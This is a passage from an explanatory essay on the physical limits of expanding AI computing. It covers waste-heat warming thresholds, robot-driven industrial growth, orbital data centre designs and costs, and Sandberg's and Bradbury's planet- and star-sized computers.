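If robots could build power plants and factories could build more robots, the construction delays that now hold back computing would shrink. Energy use would then grow until another limit stopped it, and fuel would take a long time to run out. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that fusing all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans would release 1.6 × 10¹³ exajoules. Humanity uses 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts, so at today's rate the deuterium would last 25 billion years.

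Heat sets a much lower limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

### How much a given amount of heat warms the Earth

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming from a simple energy balance. Sunlight reaches Earth at S = 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts it over a disc, but its surface has four times the area of that disc, so the average is S/4, or 340 watts. Earth reflects a fraction A of this, about 0.3, and absorbs the other 238 watts. If machines add Q watts per square metre, the surface settles at the temperature T for which

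S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

The factor τ allows for greenhouse gases, which let only part of the surface's radiation escape. Without machines, the same equation gives the present average temperature T₀, 288 K. Dividing one equation by the other removes τ:

(T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A)) = 1 + Q/238.

Humanity uses 20 terawatts of power, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the resulting heat warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap 2.7 watts per square metre, almost 70 times as much. So waste heat hardly matters today, except in large cities.

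One per cent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs is about 1,200 terawatts, or 2.4 watts per square metre. The formula gives a warming of 0.7 K for that much waste heat. The true figure would probably be higher, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Adding this much heat would disturb the climate roughly as much as all the greenhouse gases emitted so far.

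Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds for serious damage. At 6 K of warming, some ecological models predict a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, because the loss of some species causes others that depend on them to die out. At about 42 K of warming, the planet enters a moist greenhouse state, in which water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and the oceans slowly escape into space. Nachtrieb and Smith use a third threshold, a temperature of 373 K, at which water boils.

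The table shows how long energy use would take to grow from 20 terawatts to each level if all the energy came from fuel. Growth of 2.3 per cent a year multiplies energy use by almost ten every century. This is slightly faster than the average growth of 2.1 per cent a year between 1964 and 2024.

| Level | Waste heat | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 2.3% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
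| 1% of absorbed sunlight (0.7 K warmer) | 1,200 TW | 410 years | 180 years | 6 years |
| 6 K warmer | 10,000 TW | 630 years | 275 years | 9 years |
| 42 K warmer | 88,000 TW | 840 years | 370 years | 12 years |
| Water boils (85 K warmer) | 220,000 TW | 935 years | 410 years | 13 years |

Boiling the oceans takes about 180 times as much power as the first level, but that is only seven or eight more doublings. Under exponential growth, the choice of threshold matters much less than the growth rate.

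### Energy from sunlight

Solar power adds less heat than fuel does because the Sun would have delivered most of that energy anyway. Dark ground turns sunlight into heat at once. If a panel covers the ground, part of the energy first becomes electricity and turns into heat later, in a computer or a motor, but the total heat is the same. Wind and hydroelectric power also draw on energy that sunlight has already put into the air and water.

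The exception is light that Earth would have reflected. If panels reflect a fraction A′ of the light that reaches them and absorb P watts, the extra heat is

P × (A − A′)/(1 − A′).

With perfectly black panels, A′ is zero and the extra heat is 0.3P. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they only redirect existing flows of heat. That is true of panels that replace an equally dark surface, but black panels on bright desert add heat by absorbing sunlight the desert would have reflected.

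The advantage over fuel is also smaller for real panels than the formula suggests, because P counts all the light absorbed, not just the electricity produced. A black panel that is 20 per cent efficient absorbs five watts of light for each watt of electricity. If the surface beneath it would have reflected 30 per cent of that light, the panel adds 1.5 watts of heat to the planet. A nuclear plant that is 40 per cent efficient adds 2.5 watts for each watt of electricity. More efficient panels would widen the gap, as would placing them over open water, which reflects very little light.

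Covering the whole planet with black panels would capture 173,000 terawatts of sunlight and warm the surface by about 27 K. Any further solar energy would have to come from mirrors or collectors in space, and would heat the planet as much as the same amount of energy from fuel.

The source of the energy therefore affects how many computers Earth can hold. The 3,000-fold increase in Earth's energy supply that Davidson and colleagues allow for would bring it to about 60,000 terawatts. Fusion reactors producing that much would warm the planet by 30 K. Perfectly efficient black solar panels would warm it by about 10 K, which still exceeds the threshold for ecological collapse.

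### Forecasts that assume steady growth

Balbi and Lingam assume that human energy use grows at a constant rate from 0.7 terawatts in about 1800 for as long as the planet stays habitable. At 1 per cent a year, habitable conditions would end within roughly 1,000 years of that date. Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1800, so it is already well above the level that 1 per cent growth would have produced. From today's level, 1 per cent growth would bring 6 K of warming in about 630 years.

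Balbi and Lingam also estimate the longest time for which such growth could continue on any Earth-like planet. They assume that the planet starts at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone and that waste heat warms it until it is as hot as a planet at the inner edge. At 1 per cent growth, they find that this would take less than 1,000 years. They put the maximum power at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which rates civilisations by their energy use, with 1 equal to 10¹⁶ watts.

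Those two results appear to contain a unit error. For the Sun, the sunlight at the zone's two edges differs by about 0.67 times the amount Earth receives, or roughly 900 watts per square metre. Putting 900 into the published formulas gives about 1,350 years and a rating of 1.17. Putting in 0.67, as if it were already in watts per square metre, gives about 620 years and 0.85, which matches the reported values. The error doesn't affect the thresholds of 6 K and 42 K. The timing depends little on the exact limit, since raising the permitted heat by a factor of more than 1,000 only about doubles the time.

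Nachtrieb and Smith write the time to any limit as t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is roughly the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present use. For boiling the oceans, k is 10, which gives 333 years at 3 per cent growth and 67 years at 15 per cent. For using up the oceans' deuterium, k is 22, so at 15 per cent growth it would run out in 147 years, about 80 years after the oceans boiled.

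The 15 per cent figure is the recent annual growth rate of electricity demand from data centres. But the 67-year calculation applies it to all human energy use from the start, and data centres account for less than 0.3 per cent of that use. If only data centres grew at 15 per cent a year from their present level, their heat would take about a century to boil the oceans.

A second assumption makes the estimated time slightly too long. The value k = 10 corresponds to a starting temperature of 255 K, which Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 K reduces k to 9.3 and the time to 62 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also run a simulation in which demand keeps growing until the deuterium runs out in about 2200, decades after the heat would have made the planet uninhabitable.

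The weakest assumption is that 15 per cent growth could last so long. Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons why it might not, including rising electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of training data. Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain if industry moved into space. The arithmetic doesn't depend on Smith's employer, but it is conditional on growth continuing and is not a forecast of the 2090s.

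### Factories that double every year

Forethought argues that growth much faster than 15 per cent is possible. In what it calls an industrial explosion, AI first directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold within a few years. If energy use per unit of output stayed at its present level, this would take 200 terawatts and warm the Earth by only a tenth of a degree. Robots then replace the workers, and robots and factories begin to build more robots and factories. Forethought tentatively estimates that their stock would at first take about a year to double.

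Forethought reaches this figure in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. If all that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would reproduce its own value in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one. The second assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, because it works day and night and matches the best human workers. It would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years to cover the cost of new factories, then shortens it again because AI would also replace the paid mental work of making a robot.

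Both calculations assume that owners reinvest all of the factories' output in building more factories. Economies now reinvest roughly a fifth of their output. At that share, the doubling time would be five years instead of one, and energy use would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight in 30 years instead of six. Factories also depend on mines, railways, ports and power grids, which need more capital for each dollar of output. In a typical rich economy, all capital is worth about three years of output, compared with two in manufacturing. Including this additional capital would lengthen the doubling time by about half.

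Energy also limits how fast industry can grow. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture required. A fleet of panels that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of 69 per cent, so building new panels would use 69 per cent of the fleet's output, leaving less than a third for robots, computers and everything else. Annual doubling is therefore barely possible in principle with present panels, and doubling every eight months would use all of the fleet's output.

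Generating 1,200 terawatts would also take about 30 million square kilometres of solar panels, the area of Africa, if they averaged 40 watts of electricity per square metre over day and night. Half of them would be installed in the final year, about 5,000 times the roughly 3,000 square kilometres installed worldwide in 2024. Nuclear plants would need far less land, but they take years to build today, and all their waste heat would add to the Earth's heat load.

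Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all gone through periods of doubling this fast, about every two years. But they were small parts of a large economy that supplied their steel, labour and electricity. An industrial explosion would have to expand the suppliers at the same pace. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Annual doubling therefore looks like the fastest pace that present technology could support, and a doubling time of several years is more plausible at first. Forethought expects later machines to be much quicker, perhaps doubling in days or weeks, because fruit flies and rats do so. Those animals show that complex machinery can copy itself quickly, but they only have to make more of their own kind, while a robot economy must also produce chips, turbines and mining equipment.

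Forethought suggests that Earth could support about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, using 5 per cent of incoming sunlight. Together they would use 10,000 terawatts. If that power came from fuel instead of sunlight, the heat released would warm Earth by about 6 K. Heat could therefore become a problem at about the size where Forethought expects the expansion to end.

The oceans would delay the warming, which would make very fast growth harder to control. Heating the top 100 metres of the oceans by 6 K takes about 1.8 × 10⁹ joules per square metre of the Earth's surface. If output doubled every year, the water would warm by 6 K at least a year after waste heat had passed the level that would eventually cause that warming, and by then output would have doubled again. People who waited for damage to appear before they stopped building would already have committed the planet to much more.

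Engineers could offset some of the heat by reflecting sunlight with particles in the air or sunshades in space, as Balbi and Lingam note. At most, they could block all 121,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth now absorbs, which would let industry release the same amount of waste heat without changing Earth's temperature. That would end outdoor photosynthesis and solar power on the ground. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach this limit in less than 13 years.

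### Crises that come faster and faster

Some models predict that growth will falter before it reaches the heat limit. Luis Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007) that wages, patents and economic output rise faster than a city's population. A city with twice as many people typically has a little more than twice the output, because each person has more contacts. Output is proportional to Nᵝ, where N is the population and β is about 1.15.

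In their model, part of this output maintains the existing population and the rest supports growth:

dN/dt = aNᵝ − bN.

Here a measures how much growth the output can support, and b measures the resources needed for upkeep. Because β exceeds 1, the equation predicts that the population becomes infinite after a time of roughly N₀¹⁻ᵝ/(a(β − 1)), where N₀ is the starting population. An innovation that changes a or b can save a city from running out of resources before then, but the new cycle of growth starts from a larger N₀, so each crisis arrives sooner than the last.

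With β at 1.15, the interval shrinks slowly. It falls to 71 per cent of its length when the population grows tenfold, and to half when the population grows a hundredfold. The human population won't grow a hundredfold on Earth, but a population of robots that doubled every year would do so in less than seven years. The shrinking interval could therefore be a bigger problem for an industrial explosion than for the cities the model describes, if robots benefit from contact with one another as people do, though nobody has shown that they would.

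In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves with a finite-time singularity to world population, economic output and stock prices, adding oscillations that become more frequent as the date of the singularity approaches. They estimated that date as 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a change of regime. World population had already departed from such a curve by 2001, and curves with several adjustable oscillations can fit past data well without predicting future data.

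Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett extended the argument from cities to whole planets in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022). They suggest that a civilisation connected closely enough behaves like a single global city, and that its crises eventually come faster than it can innovate. They call the resulting collapse burnout. A civilisation that foresaw this could instead give up growth and aim for stability and well-being. They call this homeostatic awakening, after homeostasis, the way a living body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady.

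The burnout scenario assumes that growth in demand keeps accelerating until the crisis, but high prices normally reduce demand before a resource runs out. Energy use per person has been flat or falling in many rich countries for decades, without collapse or a deliberate decision to stop growing. The scenario is more plausible where competition prevents restraint, as it might between states or companies racing to build the largest robot industry.

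Levelling off would also give humanity much more time. Growth of 2.3 per cent adds 0.46 terawatts in the first year. If humanity added that same amount every year, it would take about 2,600 years to reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, compared with 180 years if growth continued at 2.3 per cent. Balbi and Lingam consider two ways for a technological species to survive, ending exponential growth and moving energy use off the planet.

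### The radiators and panels of an orbital data centre

A computer in orbit does not add its heat to the Earth, apart from a little radiation that happens to strike the planet. It has to shed that heat by radiation alone, however. At the 459 watts per square metre that an ideal black surface radiates at 300 K, one megawatt requires

1,000,000/459 ≈ 2,200 square metres.

A flat panel that radiates from both faces could be half that size, about 33 metres on a side.

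Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates what one megawatt of computing requires in more realistic conditions. Pumps, communications and other equipment raise the total power to 1.25 megawatts. The radiator runs at 350 K, or 77 °C. It emits 651 watts per square metre because its surface is not ideal and part of the spacecraft is in its view. It also absorbs 150 watts per square metre from its surroundings, so it removes a net 501 watts per square metre and needs a radiating area of about 2,500 square metres.

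The radiators have similar areas but very different temperatures. At 300 K, Turyshev's radiator would lose only about 200 watts per square metre after subtracting the heat it absorbs, and would need an area of 6,200 square metres. Chips that tolerate higher temperatures therefore save a lot of weight. But the chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow to it, and they lose efficiency and wear out sooner when they run hot.

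The solar panels are larger than the radiators, even though public debate has focused on cooling. Turyshev's one-megawatt design needs 5,640 square metres of panels, including a margin for their gradual loss of power. The panels weigh 16.9 tonnes and the radiators 12.5. The structure, propulsion and other parts bring the total to between 34 and 59 tonnes.

These figures assume an orbit that follows the line between day and night, where sunlight is almost continuous. In an ordinary low orbit, the spacecraft would spend up to 36 minutes of every 95 in the Earth's shadow, so it would need several more tonnes of batteries and over 50% more panel area to charge them.

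A Falcon 9 rocket can carry at most about 22 tonnes to low orbit, so one megawatt would take two or three launches by weight. Matching the 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle would take between 1,600 and 2,800 launches. Falcon 9 flew about 165 times in 2025, and at that rate the job would take up every flight for ten to seventeen years.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a lighter design without separate radiators. Each panel, one to four square metres in area, holds chips between a layer of solar cells and a backing that is both structure and radiator. The physics is favourable, because a flat plate that faces the Sun and absorbs and emits radiation equally well settles at about 331 K (58 °C) if it radiates from both sides. This temperature already accounts for the chips' heat, since their electricity comes from the same sunlight.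 The drawback is that the chips are far apart, so the design is better suited to answering users' requests than to training one large model across many processors.

### Costs and company plans

Turyshev compares the cost of an orbital data centre with the cost of buildings, cooling and power supply on the ground, which is $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. If the spacecraft weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, orbit can compete only if building and launching it cost less than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is about $3,400 per kilogram. Communications and operations costs would lower the limit further.

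Turyshev calculates that if a tenth of the spacecraft fail each year, a five-year mission costs 27 per cent more for each unit of computing it delivers. Working chips in orbit also lose value as better ones become available on the ground. If the best chips improve by 20 per cent a year, the two effects together raise the effective cost by a factor of 1.93. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, as it has since 2000, the factor is about 2.1. An intelligence explosion that improved chips faster would make hardware launched a few years earlier nearly worthless.

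*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) examines repairs in orbit, which could extend a spacecraft's life but would not reduce the radiator area, the mass needed for each kilowatt or the limits on sending data to the ground.

The data limit may be less serious for AI than for other services. Turyshev calculates that a one-megawatt spacecraft with a laser link of 200 gigabits per second, in contact with the ground a fifth of the time, could exchange about 15 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour of computing. This rules out work that constantly draws on large stores of data on Earth. But if a written answer from an AI system takes 10 kilobytes and 0.3 watt-hours, the link could carry more than 400 times the traffic required. The spacecraft would still need relay satellites so that users don't have to wait for the next contact.

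Google's 2025 Suncatcher study proposes clusters of 81 satellites, carrying Google's own AI chips and linked by lasers, about 650 kilometres above the Earth. Google expects launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, that price would leave between $50 and $800 per kilogram for building the spacecraft, which is very little for flight hardware. Google says that cooling, communication with the ground and reliability still need substantial engineering, but it sees no basic physical obstacle.

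Starcloud, an American start-up, put an NVIDIA H100 processor into orbit in November 2025. Its white paper describes a five-gigawatt data centre with solar panels four kilometres on a side, or 16 square kilometres. Starcloud answers the objection about cooling by saying that a square metre of black plate at 20 °C radiates 838 watts from its two faces, which is correct for an ideal plate far from other sources of heat. Under Turyshev's assumptions, the same computing power would require 28 square kilometres of panels and 12.5 square kilometres of radiating surface.

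SpaceX has the largest plans. In early 2026 it asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Nachtrieb and Smith note that the company cited progress towards a civilisation able to use the Sun's full output. When it took over the AI company xAI in February 2026, SpaceX spoke of launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. That is 10 kilograms per kilowatt, between a sixth and a third of Turyshev's estimate.

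SpaceX's figure is hard to reach with known hardware. The lightest solar arrays in Turyshev's survey produce 165 watts per kilogram, which implies about 8 kilograms of panels for each kilowatt of computing. The lightest radiators, at 350 K, would add almost 4 more, bringing the total above 10 kilograms before counting the structure, engines or antennas. Lighter arrays, hotter radiators or a combined panel could close the gap. SpaceX also makes its own satellites and rockets, so its costs may be well below public prices. No one has yet demonstrated any of this at megawatt scale.

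### Whether orbit avoids the heat limit

Launching a computer also heats the Earth. Zhu and Zhu argue that an orbital data centre must run long enough to save more heat than its launch released. A Falcon 9 burns about 150 tonnes of kerosene, which releases roughly 6.5 × 10¹² joules. Three launches to put one megawatt of computing in orbit would thus release as much heat as a one-megawatt computer on the ground gives off in about seven months. Manufacturing the spacecraft would release more, but a computer that lasted five years would probably still save more heat than its manufacture and launch released.

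At the scale of an industrial explosion, moving 1,200 terawatts of computing into orbit would mean launching 41 billion tonnes, even at Turyshev's lowest figure of 34 kilograms per kilowatt. That is more than 20 times the world's annual steel production. If the amount in orbit doubled every year, half of that mass would go up in the last year. With rockets as efficient as Falcon 9, that year's launches alone would release heat at an average rate of about 190 terawatts, nine times humanity's present energy use. Lighter spacecraft would reduce this heat in proportion, and building them from material from the Moon or the asteroids would avoid most of it.

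The companies want to avoid grid queues, planning disputes and shortages of land and water. They are not trying to escape the heat limit, since today's energy use would have to grow sixtyfold to approach it. American data centres are projected to need between 17 and 46 gigawatts more in 2028 than in 2023. Meeting that demand in orbit would take 17,000 to 46,000 one-megawatt spacecraft, so most new computers will have to stay on the ground for the next several years.

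## A computer the size of a planet

Companies are planning orbital data centres that would divide computing among thousands of small spacecraft, but an industry with far more material could gather its computers into one body the size of a planet, often called a Jupiter brain. Sandberg (1999) worked out the physical limits on such machines in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* and returned to them in a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. A larger machine can do more computing, but its parts take longer to exchange signals and it is harder to cool. Beyond a certain size, it behaves more like a network of computers than a single one.

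### Signal delays inside a large computer

The longest path inside a sphere of radius R is its diameter, 2R, so a signal at the speed of light c needs 2R/c to cross it. For a radius of 6,000 kilometres, slightly less than the Earth's, that is

12,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 0.04 seconds.

If every part has to receive a signal from every other part before the next step, the machine can take only 25 steps a second. If each part also has to send a request and wait for the reply, the machine can take only 12 or 13. Delays are shorter on average, because two points chosen at random in a sphere of radius R are an average of 36R/35 apart, about half the diameter.

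The same formula gives the largest machine that can stay synchronised at a given speed. If one step takes time t, the radius can be at most ct/2. A machine that takes a billion steps a second can have a radius of up to 15 centimetres. At 10¹⁵ steps a second, about the fastest that molecules can switch without breaking their bonds, the limit is 0.15 micrometres.

How much a signal delay matters depends on its ratio to the time one local step takes. In the human brain, signals take between a few milliseconds and a tenth of a second to arrive, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the ratio is between 0.1 and 10. It is about 0.3 for a microprocessor and 40 million for a planet-sized machine whose parts take a billion steps a second. For a person who made one decision a second, a comparable delay would be fifteen months.

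A large machine can still work as a whole if it has several levels that run at different speeds. Sandberg points to the human nervous system, in which fast low-level systems handle most vision and movement, and slower systems step in when necessary. In a planet-sized computer, blocks with a radius of 15 centimetres could each take a billion steps a second. Regions with a radius of 15 kilometres could coordinate their blocks 10,000 times a second. The whole planet could coordinate its regions 25 times a second, slowly enough that the lower levels would seem to respond at once.

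Human thought as a whole works on a timescale of about a tenth of a second. A mind running at that speed could therefore span 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. A mind that ran as fast as its circuits would have to be far smaller or far less unified.

Shrinking the parts adds computing power without adding any delay. A switch of size r needs at least r/c to complete a step, and a cubic metre has room for about 1/r³ switches, so a cubic metre can perform at most about c/r⁴ steps a second. Halving the switches' size raises this limit sixteenfold. However, very small switches make more errors because of thermal noise, cosmic rays and electrons that tunnel through barriers. Packing in more activity also produces more heat per cubic metre, and for most designs heat sets a much tighter limit than signal speed.

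### The largest computer that can cool itself

For a black sphere that produces P watts per cubic metre and stays at temperature T, the cooling-limited radius comes from setting the heat produced equal to the heat radiated:

(4/3)πR³ × P = 4πR² × σT⁴.

Solving for the radius gives R = 3σT⁴/P. The formula assumes that heat spreads easily through the interior and that the sky around the sphere is cold and empty. The table shows the radius for three kinds of computing material at three temperatures.

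| Material | Heat per cubic metre | 300 K | 1,000 K | 3,600 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | 100 million watts | 14 micrometres | 1.7 mm | 29 cm |
| Quantum-dot circuits | 62,000 watts | 2.2 cm | 2.8 m | 460 m |
| Brain tissue | 14,300 watts | 10 cm | 12 m | 2 km |

The brain figure corresponds to 20 watts in 1.4 litres. At 300 K, a sphere of this material could have a radius of up to about 10 centimetres, compared with 7 centimetres for a sphere with the volume of a human brain. The quantum-dot circuits are a proposed design that represents bits by the positions of electrons in tiny traps.

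Sandberg's essay uses 3,600 K because molecular materials melt above that temperature, but a working computer would almost certainly fail at a much lower temperature. According to his 1999 paper, simulated molecular gears may begin to fail at 600 to 1,000 K. Even at 1,000 K, a ball of processor chips could be no larger than a peppercorn.

A computer that can run hotter can be much larger. Doubling the temperature multiplies the maximum radius by 16 and the volume by 4,096 if each operation releases as much heat as before. For a machine at the Landauer limit, the volume increases by a factor of only 512.

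A computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could give off only 4.8 watts of heat per cubic metre at 3,600 K. At 300 K the limit falls to 0.23 milliwatts, about one sixty-millionth of what brain tissue gives off. A passively cooled Jupiter brain would therefore use very little power for its mass, although some writers expect power per kilogram to rise as technology advances. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* concludes that planet-sized computers must be either reversible or mostly passive storage.

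### Pumping the heat out

A coolant can carry heat from the interior to radiators much larger than the sphere's surface. The coolant pipes take up room that could hold computers, and the outer layers need the most pipes because heat from everything inside has to pass through them.

Sandberg's model lets V stand for the volume of computing material within a distance R of the centre. This material produces PV watts. If a square metre of pipe can carry X watts outwards, the pipes need an area of PV/X at that distance. Whatever is left of the spherical surface can hold computers:

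dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X.

Writing a for P/X, the solution is

V = (4π/a³)(a²R² − 2aR + 2 − 2e⁻ᵃᴿ).

When R is much smaller than 1/a, the sphere is almost solid computer. When R is much larger than 1/a, the first term in the brackets outweighs the others and V is close to 4πR²X/P. Nearly the whole surface then consists of pipes, so the heat that can leave, and therefore the computing volume, grows only with the surface area, as R². The share of the sphere that does computing falls as 1/R.

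The essay's example is a sphere with a radius of one kilometre, filled with quantum-dot circuits and cooling pipes that carry 100,000 watts per square metre. The essay puts the computing material at 7.7 million cubic metres, or about 0.1 per cent of the sphere. Its formula actually gives 20 million cubic metres, or 0.5 per cent, but the conclusion that the machine would be almost entirely pipes still holds.

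The value of X matters more, and 100,000 watts per square metre looks low for a warm machine. Water that flows at one metre per second and warms by one degree carries 4.2 million watts through each square metre. At that value, computers would fill 18 per cent of the same sphere, ignoring return pipes and the energy needed to overcome friction. A value of 100,000 watts per square metre is more reasonable for very cold machines. Sandberg estimates that superfluid helium, which flows without friction near absolute zero, could carry about 12,000 watts per square metre along a one-metre pipe.

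Heat pumped to the surface must still be radiated away. The 20 million cubic metres of circuits would produce 1.25 terawatts of heat. Radiating that much at 300 K would take 2,700 square kilometres, more than 200 times the surface area of the sphere, so most of the radiators would have to be far outside it.

Pumped cooling also increases delays, because a large pumped machine has to grow 41 per cent wider to double its computing power, compared with 26 per cent for a solid one. The pipes leave more room for computers near the centre, but this helps little, because the computers' average distance from the centre is still two-thirds of the radius, compared with three-quarters in a uniform sphere.

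### Why slower machines can be larger

A reversible gate running at half speed gives off a quarter as much heat per second, so a sphere of such gates that cools from its surface can have four times the radius and 64 times the volume. The larger sphere does 32 times as much work in total, since each cubic metre does half as much as before.

Sandberg applies this to the quantum-dot sphere at 3,600 K. Slowing the circuits to about 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat each one produces by a factor of 1,000 and raises the sphere's maximum radius from about 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger machine would perform about 30 million times as many operations per second but need a billion times as much material, so slowing the circuits makes sense only when heat is a tighter limit than matter.

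The machine also becomes less unified as it grows. At half speed, a signal can travel twice as far during one step, so each synchronised region can have eight times the volume. But the whole machine has 64 times the volume, so it contains eight times as many regions.

With pumped cooling, slower circuits increase total output even when the machine stays the same size. In the one-kilometre sphere, a thousandfold reduction in heat lets the designers remove most of the pipes and fill 86 per cent of the space with computers. The sphere would then hold almost 180 times as much computing material and, even at 3 per cent of full speed, would do five or six times as much work.

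In a 6,000-kilometre sphere, these circuits would have to run about 110 times slower at 3,600 K, or 16,000 times slower at 300 K. These figures assume that heat keeps falling with the square of the speed, which the heat from correcting errors eventually prevents.

Sandberg's 1999 paper estimates how large a machine could be if error correction were its only source of heat:

R < 3σT³ / [ρk ln 2 × (ε + e⁻ᴱ/ᵏᵀ)].

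Here ρ is the number of bits per cubic metre, and ε is the fraction of bits that cosmic rays and other outside causes disturb each second. The last term is the fraction disturbed by heat, which depends on the energy barrier E that keeps a bit in place. The best temperature is intermediate, because a very cold machine radiates too little to remove the heat from correcting outside errors, and a very hot one suffers too many thermal errors.

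In his example, with 10¹⁸ bits per cubic metre and one bit in a million disturbed each second, the best temperature is about 480 K. The largest radius is then about 1.5 billion kilometres, ten times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so gravity or a shortage of material would limit the machine long before heat did. But that density is very low. Molecular memory could hold about 5 × 10²⁷ bits per cubic metre, according to an estimate the same paper cites, and at that density the formula gives a maximum radius of only 300 metres. A planet full of dense memory would need much better protection against errors.

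### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

Sandberg sketched three machines to show how the limits combine. One of them, Zeus, is a Jupiter brain, a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It is nearly as large as a solid diamond can be, because at a radius of 9,760 kilometres the pressure at the centre would begin to crush the bonds between the atoms. A structure with half the density could have twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

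Each of Zeus's processing nodes is 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in the picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds) a node takes for one step. A node has 100 links, 99 to nearby nodes and one to a distant part of the machine. This arrangement, called a small-world network, lets a message reach any node through a short series of links.

Each node's single distant link takes up far more room than the node. It runs an average of 12,000 kilometres through the interior in a light guide a tenth of a micrometre across. Two nodes share each link, but each node's share of the wiring still has about 2,200 times the node's volume. So the nodes occupy only a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, where they are easiest to cool, and light guides fill the rest. A larger sphere would be worse, because the number of nodes grows as R³ in Sandberg's scaling, and their total wiring as R⁴. Real light guides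 might need even more room, since a tenth of a micrometre is less than the wavelength of visible light.

The paper gives Zeus 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, but a layer of that thickness has room for only 5 × 10²⁸. If each of those 5 × 10²⁸ nodes performed one operation per picosecond, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The total could be much higher, because a node is large enough to contain many small processors. A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to cross an average long-distance link, during which a node completes 40 billion operations.

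Zeus runs at 4 K, barely warmer than the 3 K radiation that fills space. At that temperature its surface can shed only 10 gigawatts of heat, about ten times the power of the largest data centre of 2026. That limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10³² bits a second, or one bit for every 200 million operations. Almost all its computing would therefore have to be reversible.

Sending messages takes energy too. If Zeus lost all the energy in its signals, 10 gigawatts would allow each link to carry only about 70 bits per second. Sandberg expects such a machine to reuse most of that energy, but communication could still account for much of the machine's heat.

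Uranos is a swarm of computers and solar collectors around a Sun-like star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It converts about 30 per cent of the star's output into usable power, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ watts (the paper's figure is 3 × 10²⁵). At 395 K, that power could erase 3 × 10⁴⁶ bits a second, about 10¹⁴ times as many as Zeus. But a signal between two parts of Uranos takes eleven minutes on average, so the swarm would be far less unified than Zeus. Sandberg suggests combining the two designs, with the swarm doing the processing and cold bodies like Zeus orbiting outside it as archives.

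Chronos is a design that would avoid long delays by using matter denser than an atomic nucleus. It would pack about 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms, half the mass of a star cluster, into a sphere with a radius of 100 kilometres. A black hole of that mass has a radius of about 740,000 kilometres, so Chronos would collapse long before its builders finished compressing it. Sandberg proposed supporting it with rapid rotation, but rotation can reduce a black hole's radius by at most half, which is far too little to prevent the collapse.

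### Matrioshka brains

Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, argued that the Jupiter brain was already obsolete. A body of Jupiter's size could not use all the power of a star without melting. If Jupiter had to radiate the Sun's entire output, its surface would reach about 18,000 K, about three times as hot as the Sun's. A Jupiter brain would also waste much of its energy pumping coolant. Building many smaller Jupiter brains would not solve the problem, because each would heat its neighbours.

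Bradbury proposed surrounding a star with shells of computers, a design he called a Matrioshka brain after nested Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight and gives off heat at a lower temperature, the next shell runs on that heat, and so on outwards until the last shell radiates into space. Messages travel mostly inwards, where the paths are shorter. In his longer paper, *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), he also allowed for versions without a star if they had another large source of power.

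Bradbury thought that Matrioshka brains suited the largest problems, but that a Jupiter brain might solve some problems faster. When a correspondent remarked that a larger brain would think more slowly, Bradbury agreed that growth brought diminishing returns.

The reuse of heat sounds like an obvious gain, but Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, shows that it adds nothing for the best possible computers. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm that captures a star's light. If its outer surface has temperature T, and the star has luminosity L and surface temperature T*, the sphere can erase at most

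r = (4/3) × L/(k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

bits per second. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries a third more entropy than the same heat would carry by conduction. Now put a second shell, at temperature T₂, around a first at T₁. The two brackets add up to

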